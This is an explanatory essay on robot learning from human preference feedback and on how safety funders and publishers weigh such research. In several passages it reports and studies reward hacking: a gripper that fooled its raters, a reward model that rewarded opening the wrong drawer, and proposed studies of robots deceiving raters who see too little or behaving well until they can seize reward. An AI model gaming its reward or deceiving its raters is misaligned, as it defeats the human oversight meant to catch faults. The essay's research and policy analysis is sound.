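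Hwang and colleagues tested this on camera images of two cubes in a simulator. An ordinary reward model for picking up the larger cube was 83% accurate on familiar colours. When the researchers swapped the colours, accuracy fell to 17%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model was mostly following colour. Training on two tasks with reasons raised accuracy on swapped colours to 71%. Training on four tasks raised it to 96% with reasons, but only to 53% without them. The extra tasks helped partly because the larger cube was red in some and blue in others.

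People would not have to explain every choice. In a version that used measurements instead of images, giving reasons for a quarter of the comparisons raised accuracy on swapped colours from 54% to 78%. But a program supplied both the choices and the reasons, and its reasons were always relevant. People may give vague reasons or leave out the one that mattered.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) reports a related problem with a real robot arm. The arm had to move around a kitchen while keeping its distance from a cat and a stove, but its demonstrations had left one of those requirements unclear. Ten standard preference questions failed to teach it the missing requirement, partly because few of the available paths avoided both the cat and the stove. People can express a preference for safety only if the software shows them a pair of clips that differ in safety.

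### People who want different things

The feeding robot at least had a single goal to learn. A robot with many users may not, because people can disagree without anyone being mistaken. Standard methods treat such disagreement as noise, and Casper and colleagues point out that the learned goal then reflects the majority's preferences.

Suppose ten people use the same model of exoskeleton. Six value a brisk gait at 0.9 and a cautious one at 0.6. The other four value the cautious gait at 0.9 and the brisk one at only 0.2, because it makes them afraid of falling. If all ten compare the two gaits, brisk wins 60% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry model gives it a slightly higher reward (by $\log 1.5$, or about 0.4). A policy that maximises this reward always chooses the brisk gait for everyone. The average value is then 0.62, although the cautious gait would have given 0.72. The comparisons led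 to the lower average because they recorded only which gait each person preferred, not how much it mattered to them.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, propose training a few policies, each for a group of similar users. Their software starts with several reward models and assigns each person to the group whose model best explains their answers. It then retrains each model mainly on its own group's answers and repeats both steps. Everyone else's answers keep a small weight, which prevents the model for a group with few members from fitting a handful of mistakes. In the exoskeleton example, two groups would give all ten people a gait they value at 0.9.

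The researchers tested this on four simulated walking robots, with 30 artificial users that weighted qualities such as stability, speed and energy use differently. Each user labelled 50 or 100 short clips as good or bad. Dividing the users into three or five groups generally gave better results than one shared policy or a separate policy for each user, both on average and for the least satisfied 30% of users. One shared policy did not account for differences between users, while separate policies had too few labels to learn from. The advantage largely remained when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels.

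Having few policies also makes safety testing more practical. The United States requires software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation for medical powered leg exoskeletons, and repeating that work for every user's policy would be very expensive. But the experiment measured how well each policy matched its users' tastes and did not separately measure injury. A group of people who enjoy walking too fast would get a policy that walks too fast, so grouping helps policies match users' wishes, but physical safety still needs other checks.

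### How feedback during training helps

The strongest evidence for human feedback comes from the same Atari experiments that revealed the loopholes. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. When feedback continued, performance sometimes dropped for a while as the agent exploited an error, but the rater soon saw clips of the new behaviour and gave answers that corrected the reward. An engineer can also revise a written reward after watching a robot misbehave, but continued feedback makes such corrections a routine part of training.

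Retraining the reward model on comparisons of the policy's new attempts does not always work. In what they describe as a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues did this for 50 rounds, each time adding ten attempts from the latest policy and comparing them with one another and with the older attempts. The reward model still predicted the comparisons well, but the robot still performed badly. Casper and colleagues suggest one way errors can persist. If the reward model undervalues some good behaviour, the policy stops producing it, so raters never get a chance to say that it was better.

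If a real robot is corrected only after it makes a mistake, someone may already have been hurt. Kazantzidis (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, describes a way to avoid this by collecting feedback in a simulator, which the software learns from recordings of earlier behaviour. A person controls the agent inside the simulator to produce informative situations, including ones that would be dangerous in reality, then compares pairs of clips and gives a reason for each choice. In experiments with real users, adding safety reasons to the preferences made the agent significantly safer when deployed. The method depends on the simulator being accurate about danger, which is difficult if the recordings contain few accidents.

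People can also ask for care directly, as Torne and colleagues' raters did on a separate axis. The timing of feedback may also matter. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reports a virtual-reality experiment in which people judged how a robot moved around them. Some gave feedback whenever they wanted, and others when the system asked. Volunteered feedback more accurately reflected how safe people felt. In most preference-based learning, however, the software decides when to ask.

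Learned reward models can also recognise failures, as Robometer does, but they are much worse at detecting when a robot succeeds carelessly. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three robot reward models with human evaluators' scores for real robot attempts. For simple picking and placing, the models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs of attempts in the same order as the evaluators. For tool use, agreement was only 52% to 62%, barely better than guessing. In a separate example, a robot had to lift a lid without touching the bowl beneath it. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave the attempt high rewards.

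These models relied mainly on successful recordings, artificial failures, or a general model's knowledge of images and language, rather than on people's comparisons of real attempts. The result therefore supports human judgement, because the evaluators noticed faults that the models missed. Showing one model videos of real failures brought its judgements closer to the evaluators' and reduced serious errors.

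### Learned and written rewards compared on harm

Few studies directly compare how much harm learned and written goals cause. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 in which real people gave feedback to robots. Only four focused on robot actions that affect safety, such as collisions, and only one measured whether people felt safe. The feeding experiment by Tien and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. Its written reward accounted for the force on the patient and food that hit them, but the researchers reported only total reward and success, so the results don't show how often each robot would have hurt someone.

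Each approach has separate evidence that it can reduce harm. For learned preferences, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of research on robot arms, cites a 2024 study in which training on people's preferences between trajectories significantly reduced collisions. The survey also notes that preferences make unsafe actions less likely but don't rule them out or provide a formal guarantee of safety.

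*ContactRL* (2025) used written rewards to train a robot arm to make contact with a person, with 50 newtons as the limit for a safe force. When the reward covered only reaching the target, the arm exceeded the limit in 52% of runs. Adding a term for force cut this to 13%, and also including jerky movement and distance cut it to 0.2%. The researchers still had to balance the terms by trial and error, because giving force too much weight made the arm overly cautious.

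Engineers who write a goal can also decide how heavily to penalise a rare accident, whereas a comparison only records which option the rater preferred. If a fast handover is better than a slow one in 95 cases out of 100 but bruises someone's hand in the other five, raters will choose the fast one 95% of the time. A reward model that can't predict which handovers will cause a bruise will strongly favour speed. Yet if each fast success is worth 1 more than a slow one and each bruise is 50 worse, the fast handover is worse by 1.55 on average. Casper and colleagues describe the general problem that comparisons favour options that usually do better over options that do better on average.

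Comparisons are more useful for harms that people can recognise but engineers have not thought to measure, such as a robot handing someone a knife blade first. The two approaches can be combined, as when Atalante's wearers chose among gaits that engineers had already made stable. For physical safety, combining them is better supported than relying on either alone.

Most robot experiments are also too small to measure rare harm. If a robot injures nobody in 20 trials, its true injury rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.2% would take about 1,500 trials without an injury. A study of robot arms can therefore run enough trials to show that feedback improves the success rate at a skill, but far too few to show that it makes the robot safe.

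### Which known problems robot research has reduced

Casper and colleagues call a problem "fundamental" if solving it completely would require a method other than learning from human feedback. Researchers can still reduce such a problem, and in robotics they have made some progress since 2023:

| Problem in the 2023 catalogue | Label | Progress in robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback is either informative or quick to give | Fundamental | Clear: one viewing can answer several questions |
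| One reward cannot represent everyone | Fundamental | Some, with artificial users in simulation |
| Reward models generalise badly | Fundamental | Some, from stated reasons and recordings of failure |
| Optimising an imperfect reward leads to hacking | Fundamental | Little beyond the 2018 finding that continued feedback helps |
| People cannot judge difficult tasks | Fundamental | None, because most robot tasks are easy to judge |
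| People can be misled | Fundamental | Little beyond fixes for particular tricks |

Only the first row rests on experiments in which people taught real robots. The last two rows matter most for much more capable systems, and they are where robotics research has contributed least.

The failures in robots and games are more informative about capable systems than the successes are. The simulated gripper exploited its raters' blind spot without understanding people, because the trick earned reward. A more capable system could search for such blind spots more thoroughly. Casper and colleagues cite experiments by Alexander Pan and others in which reward hacking became more likely as agents became more capable. The fix for the gripper worked because the researchers could see what had gone wrong and knew how to make it visible. It therefore provides little evidence about a system whose mistakes its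 developers can't recognise, even if the same training method has taught that system to handle plates gently and follow its users' wishes.

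## Which feedback research to fund

A few months after the 2017 experiments, a philanthropic funder paid two roboticists to look for failures like the gripper's in real machines. The grant's later history shows how hard it is to tell what such funding achieves, and why funders need a way to compare a project's likely safety benefit with the commercial progress it may speed up.

### The Berkeley grants

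In October 2017, Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended two gifts totalling $1,450,016 to the University of California, Berkeley. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*, the money was for a four-year project led by Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, who would each give it about 20% of their time, with help from four graduate students. They planned to begin with how misspecified objectives make robots misbehave, but were free to change direction. Besides technical progress, Open Philanthropy wanted to draw leading researchers into AI safety, create a pipeline for younger ones and help the field grow.

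Levine and Dragan argued in their project proposal, *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety*, that laboratory tasks can be too simple to reveal the problem. The number of ways to abuse a hand-written reward plausibly grows exponentially as the robot's surroundings become more complex. They therefore planned to set tasks in which the reward would be easy to abuse. For example, a robot told to deliver a container of liquid might find the job easier if it emptied the container first. They also planned to stop robots mid-task, or guide them by hand, to see whether the robots learned to get around the interference. A subtler fault had already appeared in one of Levine's experiments, where a robot learning to grasp objects came to overwhelmingly prefer rubber erasers because it had found a good way early on to pick them up.

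The plan needed more capable robots, because a robot that can barely push an object has few ways to cheat. Levine and Dragan expected to build "substantially more complex capabilities" in the first year. Anyone who funds this kind of safety study therefore pays for some capability research too.

Open Philanthropy's account of the grant lists no papers or other results, and a paper's subject and date are not enough to connect it to the grant. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), by Smitha Milli and Dragan, appeared during the four years and covers a subject close to the project's: robots that learn objectives using a wrong model of the person teaching them. But Milli and Dragan credit the US National Science Foundation (NSF) with supporting the work.

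Levine later co-founded Physical Intelligence, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), and co-wrote the paper on its laundry-folding robots. By 2024 Dragan was leading AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Her Berkeley laboratory studies how AI agents can work with and around people. Open Philanthropy gave the laboratory $775,000 in February 2025, according to its page *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*. It also gave the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative $59,400 to support the laboratory.

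Levine and Dragan might both have done much the same without the safety grant. Before the grant, Levine had already trained robot arms to act directly from camera images, and Dragan had already helped to develop the assistance game and the off-switch game. This order of events therefore doesn't show that the money helped to start a robot company or produced a leader in AI safety.

The same caution applies to a second Berkeley award. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)* records $1,145,000 over three years for Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar to study how generative models could make AI systems, including those that learn by imitation or RL, more robust and easier to interpret. Abbeel later co-wrote PEBBLE, which reduced the number of comparisons a simulated robot needs, but that doesn't show the award led to it.

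### Money from the navy and from investors

Preference research can also find funding outside AI safety philanthropy. Torne and colleagues, whose robots learned to set a table carefully, thank the US Office of Naval Research, the Robotics and AI Institute and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. They give the number of the naval grant but not its size or purpose, so we can't infer that the navy asked for this method.

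Investors are offering far larger sums for robot learning in general. Physical Intelligence was seeking at least $1 billion in October (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*), nearly 700 times the 2017 Berkeley gifts. Generalist AI raised $400 million in June (Dotson, 2026, *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*). Later that month, two Chinese companies each secured funding at a valuation of $2.8 billion (Dotson, 2026, *Chinese robotics outfits AI2 Robotics and X Square Robots each secure funding*).

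A robot company with no revenue and a $20 billion valuation has a strong reason to develop any feedback method that would make its robots good enough to sell, although a valuation is not a research budget and the company has many expenses besides human feedback. A philanthropist who funds such a method may therefore only make it available slightly sooner.

### A decision rule

Let $B$ be the safety benefit of a project and $H$ the harm it does by speeding up deployment, measured in the same units. Let $q_B$ be the chance that the benefit would not arise without the project, and $q_H$ the chance that the harm would not. The project's net value is

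$$V = q_B B - q_H H.$$

People who say "it would happen anyway" often have a single probability in mind. If that probability is $a$, then $q_B$ and $q_H$ both equal $1-a$, and

$$V = (1-a)(B-H).$$

With $B=10$ and $H=6$, the net value is 4 if nobody else would do the work, 2 if there is a 50% chance that somebody would, and 0.4 if the chance is 90%. The net value shrinks towards zero but never changes sign, so a harmful project would become less harmful but never good. The critic who told Christiano that inevitability would cancel his work's benefits along with its harms was right about this case.

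Separate probabilities can change the sign. The project does more good than harm when

$$\frac{q_B}{q_H} > \frac{H}{B}.$$

$q_B$ and $q_H$ can differ if, as Christiano argued, the project mainly makes things happen sooner. They can then stand for the shares of the benefit and the harm, respectively, that depend on having the result early. Suppose a safety result would be equally useful in each of the next ten years, and another laboratory would produce it two years from now. The project then adds two years of benefit out of ten, so $q_B$ is 0.2.

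One hypothetical project halves the number of comparisons needed to train a robot arm. Another studies how robots learn to deceive raters who cannot see everything.

| | Cheaper labelling | Deceived raters |
|---|---|---|
| Safety benefit, $B$ | 10 | 8 |
| Harm from acceleration, $H$ | 6 | 10 |
| Net value if both have an 80% chance of arising anyway | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Chance the benefit would not otherwise arise, $q_B$ | 0.1 | 0.6 |
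| Chance the harm would not otherwise arise, $q_H$ | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Net value with separate chances | −0.8 | +2.8 |

Robot companies would use cheaper labelling immediately, so they would benefit from having it early. Safety researchers want it mainly for overseeing future systems, and somebody else would probably have invented it by the time those systems exist. The project looks good if a funder uses a single probability that somebody else would invent the method in time for both groups, but bad if the funder estimates that probability separately for each group. In 2017 the timing may have favoured safety researchers instead, so a funder could approve of the 2017 experiments and still reject a cheaper version of the same method today.

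The numbers for deceived raters are deliberately pessimistic, with potential harm set higher than potential benefit. But companies will fix faults that customers notice, such as a gripper that misses, whether or not anyone funds the study. They have less reason to look for faults that neither raters nor customers can see. Most of the benefit therefore depends on funding the study, while most of the harm would happen without it.

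The rule takes the harm from acceleration, $H$, as an input, and Critch would enter a much larger value than Christiano. The study of deceived raters remains worthwhile until $H$ is three times $B$, because $q_B$ is three times $q_H$. Cheaper labelling is worthwhile only if $H$ is less than a third of $B$. People who disagree about acceleration could therefore still agree to fund the study and not the cheaper labelling, provided they accept the estimates of what would happen anyway.

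A positive result also doesn't justify a grant by itself, because the same money might do more good elsewhere. If another funder would have paid for the project, a philanthropist's grant frees that funder's money for other work, which may be better or worse.

### Sorting feedback research by type

The table applies the rule to five types of research. The ratings are judgements about typical projects, and a particular project may be an exception.

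| Type of work | Who else has a reason to pay | Case for safety funding |
|---|---|---|
| Label efficiency | Robot companies | Weak, except for small medical markets |
| General reward models | Robot companies and large AI companies | Weak for recognising success, stronger for recognising danger |
| Conflicting users | Companies, on behalf of paying customers | Moderate, and strongest for bystanders |
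| Raters who see too little | Companies, if customers notice the faults | Strong |
| Measurement of harm | Companies, mostly for private use | Strong |

**Label efficiency.** A method that needs fewer answers makes training cheaper for everyone, whatever they are training. Critch already scored preference learning low on neglect in 2020, and commercial interest in robots has grown since. Exoskeletons are a reasonable exception. Each question requires the patient to walk again, so needing fewer of them helps. The market is also small, and a more comfortable gait does little to bring dangerous AI closer, so $H$ is near zero and even a small benefit can justify the work.

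Robometer and RoboReward are general reward models that let robots practise with less human labelling, which is valuable to any company that runs a fleet. Google is already improving its own model for evaluating robots. Companies have less reason to collect videos in which a robot finishes the job but squeezes too hard or passes too close to someone. Liang and colleagues suggested using safety labels to train Robometer to recognise danger, and a funder could pay for those labels without also paying to improve how well the model detects success.

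**Conflicting users.** Companies will pay to learn what different customers like, but they have less reason to ask pedestrians who have to step around a customer's delivery robot, or to improve results for the few customers whom a popular setting suits worst. Studies of these two groups deserve safety money more than another method for matching a robot to its owner's taste does.

Robots are well suited to studying raters who see too little, because a researcher can hide something from the raters and measure it separately. For example, in Levine and Dragan's liquid task, raters could compare videos from a camera that cannot see inside the container, while researchers weigh the container after each delivery. If the robot learned to empty the container, the researchers would know how much training that took, how often it fooled the raters, and whether adding a second camera stopped the behavior.

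Such a study would fit "reward hacking of human oversight", one of the 21 topics in Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide for applicants to its call for technical safety research. The mistakes have to come from people, so a project that shows only that a learned reward model can be hacked does not qualify. The robot hand that fooled its raters in 2017 would meet this condition, but the feeding robot that moved its spoon behind the patient's head would not, because a program had answered every comparison correctly. Open Philanthropy also prefers studies in which the AI exploits the mistakes severely enough to matter, and in which researchers check how it behaves when no reward is on offer. For the liquid task, researchers could give the trained robot a delivery that nobody will score.

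**Measurement of harm.** Showing that injuries are rare takes more trials than most university laboratories can run. Companies will collect some of this evidence, but competitors and the public may never see it. A shared test site could compare robots trained with written rewards to robots trained with learned rewards, and record contact force, near misses and injuries to test dummies. Good results would help companies sell robots, so there would be some harm from acceleration, but bad results would give buyers and regulators a reason to wait.

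The follow-up work that Christiano favours, such as research on rare failures and on answers that overseers cannot easily check, best matches the last two types. He suggests studying rare failures by deliberately using very small datasets. He is also interested in clear cases where an AI system has information that it does not reveal. A simple physical example is a robot whose force sensors register a crushing grip that the raters cannot see. Finally, he favours creating small-scale dangerous failures in the laboratory, such as an agent that behaves well until it has a chance to seize its reward.

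He rates general improvements more highly than they score in the table. He remains excited about better feedback that combines human and AI judgement, and tentatively thinks this work does more good than harm even though it makes products more useful. He expects safety research to contribute only a small part of total capability progress, because few people do it and they are not trying to speed up capabilities. That is a good reason to use a small $H$ for most projects, but it is less convincing for a robot method that several companies could adopt within months.

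### Funding people and fields

The rule so far treats a grant as if it paid for one result. Open Philanthropy's aims in 2017 were broader, and there is a good case for them. Nobody can reliably predict which experiment will matter, and researchers who have made one safety method work can apply that experience to the next. The Berkeley project paid for about 1.6 years of professors' time. If it led one of its four students to spend an extra ten years on safety research, that could easily matter more than any paper the project produced.

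The same argument applies to harm. A student who learns to build self-improving robots can take that skill to a robot company. A funder who counts students' later safety work in $B$ should therefore count their later commercial work in $H$, and in both cases should ask what the students would have done without the grant. The funder could estimate this by comparing the later careers of people who received funding with those of applicants who narrowly missed it. As the Berkeley history shows, a funder would learn much less by following only the successful applicants.

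Coefficient Giving now has a programme for this kind of work. It pays for fellowships, courses and mentoring. The money is not intended primarily for direct research, although Coefficient Giving expects many grants to support both. More money for AI safety may also be coming, but *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next wave depends on two AI companies listing their shares. If it arrives, good projects will be more likely to find another funder, and people able to run them will become scarcer relative to money. Both changes would strengthen the case for funding people.

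### What funders ask about side effects

Funders already pay attention to $q_B$. In its early case for funding AI safety, Open Philanthropy judged that its plans would not duplicate those of other funders. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a fellowship with a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, the funder still considers neglectedness, along with importance and tractability, when looking for projects to support. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a current call for people to found new safety initiatives, is about unsolved problems that "no one owns". It is much harder to find funders asking about $q_H$.

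Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical safety research and closed in April 2025. Projects had to study large language models or offer insights that could plausibly transfer to them, so roboticists would have had to explain how their findings could apply to language models. Applicants did not have to estimate their work's side effects on capability.

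Open Philanthropy applied a useful filter to one of its topics, research on inputs that make AI systems misbehave. It wanted cases in which a system competently pursues a bad goal rather than simple mistakes, which it expected developers to reduce as they made their models more capable. In robotics, the same filter would favour a study of a robot that hides a broken plate over a study of one that drops plates because its grip is poor. The filter screens out benefits that would arise anyway, but it doesn't account for whether the research would speed up deployment.

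The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project with other governments, charities and companies. According to the institute's *Our priority research areas*, projects must help stop AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, or help design systems that don't attempt them. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the institute lists five criteria for first-stage applications: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and a team and budget able to deliver. Under feasibility, applicants must consider "potential risks and mitigation strategies", which seems to mean risks to the project. There is no separate test for capability side effects, although each funder may add its own criteria at the second stage.

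The project also offers successful applicants private investment to speed up commercial alignment products. Its backers include companies that sell AI, such as OpenAI, which pledged £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A side-effects test would be especially useful for projects that take private investment. The first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects. The project is now closed to applications, and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*.

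Among public science funders, the NSF came closer to addressing the problem. It based its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme on the position that safety "requires more than improving accuracy, efficiency" and similar measures of performance, so a project that only raised a robot's success rate would be a poor fit. The NSF awarded $10.9 million under the programme, including funding for work on safe learning in autonomous systems. The last deadline was in January 2024, and the NSF has since archived the call.

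Two calls from 2026 describe private funders' current priorities. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offered grants of up to $5 million or more for research on understanding, predicting and controlling risks from frontier AI. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) invites research on whether training can improve a model's defensive skills while barely improving its offensive ones. Here the same concern with side effects is a subject for research rather than a condition for receiving a grant.

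Funders have reasons not to require a side-effects estimate from every applicant. Applicants would have an incentive to report a low one, and the likely harm from a small study of injuries or deceived raters may not justify the paperwork. The estimate is most useful for projects that aim to produce a general training method. These applicants could say which companies would use the method first and how soon those companies would have something similar without the grant. Reviewers who know the industry could check the answer.

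Robotics projects could also give funders direct evidence of how much safety a new feedback method adds beyond the gain in skill. Suppose a new method raises a robot's success at setting a table from 70% to 90% and halves the number of broken plates. The robot may break fewer plates partly because it is better at the task. Researchers could train a second robot to the same 90% success rate with an older method, then compare the two robots' breakages and contact force.

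## Which feedback research to publish

Once a grant has paid for a new feedback method, the researchers must still decide how much of it to publish. The funding rule applies here too, but $B$ and $H$ now stand for the good and the harm that come from release alone. Researchers can publish some parts of a project and withhold others, so a project can be worth funding even if one part should stay private for a while.

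### What researchers can release

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) points out that different parts of a publication help different people. The people who gain most are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to have found it themselves, a range the paper calls the "Goldilocks zone". An insight mainly helps strong teams that narrowly missed it. Code helps weaker teams more, because strong ones can rebuild it from the publication. Weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, help teams that cannot afford the training.

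For robot learning, the likely pattern is this:

| What is released | Who gains most | How soon others would have it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Idea, with evidence that it works | Strong teams that had not tried it | Soon, if several teams are close |
| Training recipe | Teams with robots and engineers | Later than the idea, because good settings take trial and error |
| Code | Smaller teams | Within months of a detailed recipe |
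| Dataset | Teams with few robots | Slowly, because collecting it takes robots and people |
| Model weights | Teams without the data or money for training | When a rival releases a similar model |
| Failure report | Users, buyers, regulators and the developer | Soon for visible faults, perhaps never for hidden ones |

Nobody can take back any of these once other people have copies. Only hosted access is reversible, because a company that scores users' videos on its own server can change the terms or switch the server off.

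Researchers can also release a model in stages, as OpenAI did in 2019 with its language model GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published it to show that holding back the weights was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that far more people can rebuild a model from a paper than could have had the original insight.

### What happened after Robometer and RECAP

Liang and colleagues released nearly everything when they introduced Robometer in March 2026, including the reward model, its dataset and the training code. The model's weights are licensed under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell them.

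Other researchers soon used Robometer, Liang and colleagues' model. By May, *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) had treated Robometer's scores as an upper bound for its own reward, which needs fewer resources. In October, *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) included Robometer among five rival methods. LeRobot, an open robotics library from the company Hugging Face, offers the model for scoring videos, but not for training a new version. Robometer's main download page recorded 1,871 downloads in one month in mid-2026, which is a rough guide to interest because one team can download a model many times. Copies have also spread, including *Robometer 4B CoreAI* (2026), which someone converted to another format in July and which would remain available if the original disappeared.

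Physical Intelligence released much less with RECAP, its method for training robots on success labels and corrections. Amin and colleagues published the recipe in November 2025. Their conference version gives the reward formula, the rule for labelling actions, the number of practice attempts and the computing time, which ranged from 20 to 520 hours per round on a high-end graphics processor. It announces no release of code, data or weights. *RePO-VLA* (2026) reports that RECAP's official code and trained models were still unavailable when it was submitted.

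Physical Intelligence had been more open with earlier models. It released the code and weights of π0 so that anyone could adapt the model to their own robots. Its public model collection, *openpi*, also lists π0.5 but not the π0.6 family used for RECAP.

Outsiders have combined these pieces. In April 2026, about five months after the preprint, the open-source training framework RLinf added its own version of RECAP. *RePO-VLA* then ran that code on π0.5. The paper tested only learning from a fixed set of recordings, without the repeated rounds of practice in the full method. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes another version, which replaces RECAP's shared value function with a separate network for each task.

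Holding back the code therefore delayed an open version by about five months. The data and the trained model are harder to replace. exla-ai built *OpenPIE-0.6*, an imitation of π0.6, and advertises results that match or exceed the original's. But it trained the model for about six hours on one simulated dataset, and the published comparison covers quantities such as prediction error and computing speed, not how well a robot does laundry or makes espresso.

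Physical Intelligence has a commercial reason to keep its best model private. The company describes a future in which robot builders use a ready-made "intelligence layer", much as app developers pay to use an existing language model (Physical Intelligence, 2026). Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) warns that withholding research for safety is difficult to distinguish from protecting valuable property. A company not publishing a method is therefore weak evidence that it considers the method dangerous.

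### The case for holding work back

The main argument for withholding research follows from Critch's view of deployment. If society needs time to agree on laws for capable machines, researchers can give it more time by not publishing methods that speed up their development. In *Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Liu (2023) favours further work on human feedback overall, but accepts that this work could increase the advantage of big technology companies and hasten dangerous capabilities.

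The time gained by withholding a training method depends on who withholds it. If a university laboratory keeps an efficient method to itself, no company can use it. If a company withholds one, only its rivals slow down, because the company can still use the method to build robots.

A company that wanted to avoid speeding up its rivals would have to keep its results private as well as its code, because even an announcement gives rivals useful information. Amin and colleagues describe RECAP as a new combination of parts that other researchers had already explored. Much of what they added was evidence that the combination works on long, real tasks. By February 2026, *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) had cited that evidence as a motivation for its own method.

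Secrecy is also weak when many groups are working on the same thing. Suppose $n$ groups have a method within reach, and each has an independent probability $p$ of publishing it within a year. If one group stays silent, the method remains unpublished for that year with probability

$$(1-p)^{n-1}.$$

With five groups and a 30% chance for each, that is 24%. With ten groups it is 4%.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set this consideration aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Their advice is sound if a shared norm can change $p$. With five groups, if a norm cut each group's chance of publishing from 30% to 5%, the method would stay unpublished 81% of the time. Without such a norm, a group that doesn't publish gives up the credit and probably achieves little.

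Robot learning seems far from having a norm like this. LeRobot's *Unfolding Robotics* describes a project that used eight two-armed robots and about 131 hours of demonstrations to fold random T-shirts with a 90% success rate. The project then released everything. (Its test differs from Physical Intelligence's, so the success rates are not comparable.) According to The Decoder's *Xiaomi Robotics 1 shows that more data beats bigger models*, the Chinese company Xiaomi plans to release its rival model and code too.

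Withholding a dataset also hinders some groups more than others. A large company can collect its own recordings, but a university laboratory with one robot arm cannot reproduce a dataset as varied as Robometer's. If Liang and colleagues had kept it private, they would have slowed academics and small firms more than the companies most able to deploy robots in large numbers.

### What outside testers found in Robometer

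Openness also lets outsiders check whether a method works as its developers believe. Seven months after Robometer's release, *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that Robometer, like RoboReward, gave high scores to robots that handled the wrong object.

They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. A failure counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot opened the upper drawer further instead. They then ran the trained policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row of this table:

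| Reward used in training | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real arm: success | Real arm: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| The simulator's own success signal | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, with a repair | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on Robometer made the robot better at the task but also more likely to open the wrong drawer. On the real arm, wrong-drawer failures were 14.2 percentage points more common than after training on the simulator's signal (95% interval about 4 to 25 points).

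A developer could easily miss this. The usual checks are whether the reward model scores successes above failures and whether the success rate rises during training, and Robometer passed both. Before training, it ranked a success above a failure in 85% of pairs. But in most failures the robot achieved little, and Robometer ranked successes above those about 91% of the time. It ranked successes above wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time, close to chance.

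The fault grows because training favours whatever scores better than the attempts it can replace. If training keeps the policy fairly close to its starting point, the new share of each outcome $k$ is roughly

$$p_k^{\text{new}} \propto p_k\, e^{R_k/\beta},$$

where $p_k$ is its old share, $R_k$ its average score and $\beta$ a setting that limits how far the policy can move. Suppose 17% of attempts succeed, 14% open the wrong drawer and 69% fail in other ways. If the reward model scores them 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, and $\beta$ is 0.5, the shares become 30%, 25% and 45%. Both of the high-scoring outcomes replace ordinary failures. If the wrong drawer had scored only 0.3, its share would have fallen to 11%.

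This calculation needs only attempts by the untrained policy, so a developer can do it before training. Luo and colleagues used the rule to predict which of three cube arrangements would cause problems in a stacking task. In the arrangement they predicted, training on Robometer raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. The rate did not rise in the other two.

They also published a fix. Their software redraws each video to put every object not named in the instruction back in its starting place, and Robometer then scores the new version. Moving the upper drawer no longer earns any reward, and the method needs no human labels.

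Luo and colleagues had to score 5,040 attempts in each training run, so they needed extensive access to the reward model, but not to its dataset or training code. A hosted scoring service could have supported the same study if its owner had allowed critical research and kept the model unchanged throughout. Outsiders who study RECAP through a substitute get less reliable results, because the substitute may introduce its own faults or fail to reproduce those in the original.

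### Misuse is a separate question

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publication helps attackers more than defenders. The answer depends on whether each side would have the knowledge anyway, whether each can apply it, and whether an easy defence exists. They deal only with deliberate misuse, but a method can speed up the whole industry without being much use to an attacker.

Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because the vendor can write a patch within weeks and send it to every user. Vulnerabilities to physical attack are harder to patch. Drones have disrupted airports and struck oil facilities, and they can approach from too many directions for defenders to simply block their path. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication reduces security in a significant fraction of AI cases.

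By this test, Robometer seems fairly safe to release. It scores videos of robots handling objects, and an attacker would still need a robot, a policy and time for practice. Methods for teaching drones aerobatics deserve more scrutiny, even though better aerobatics would help few companies sell products sooner. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to consider what later versions of a method could do, so a paper that covers only harmless stunts could still be risky to publish.

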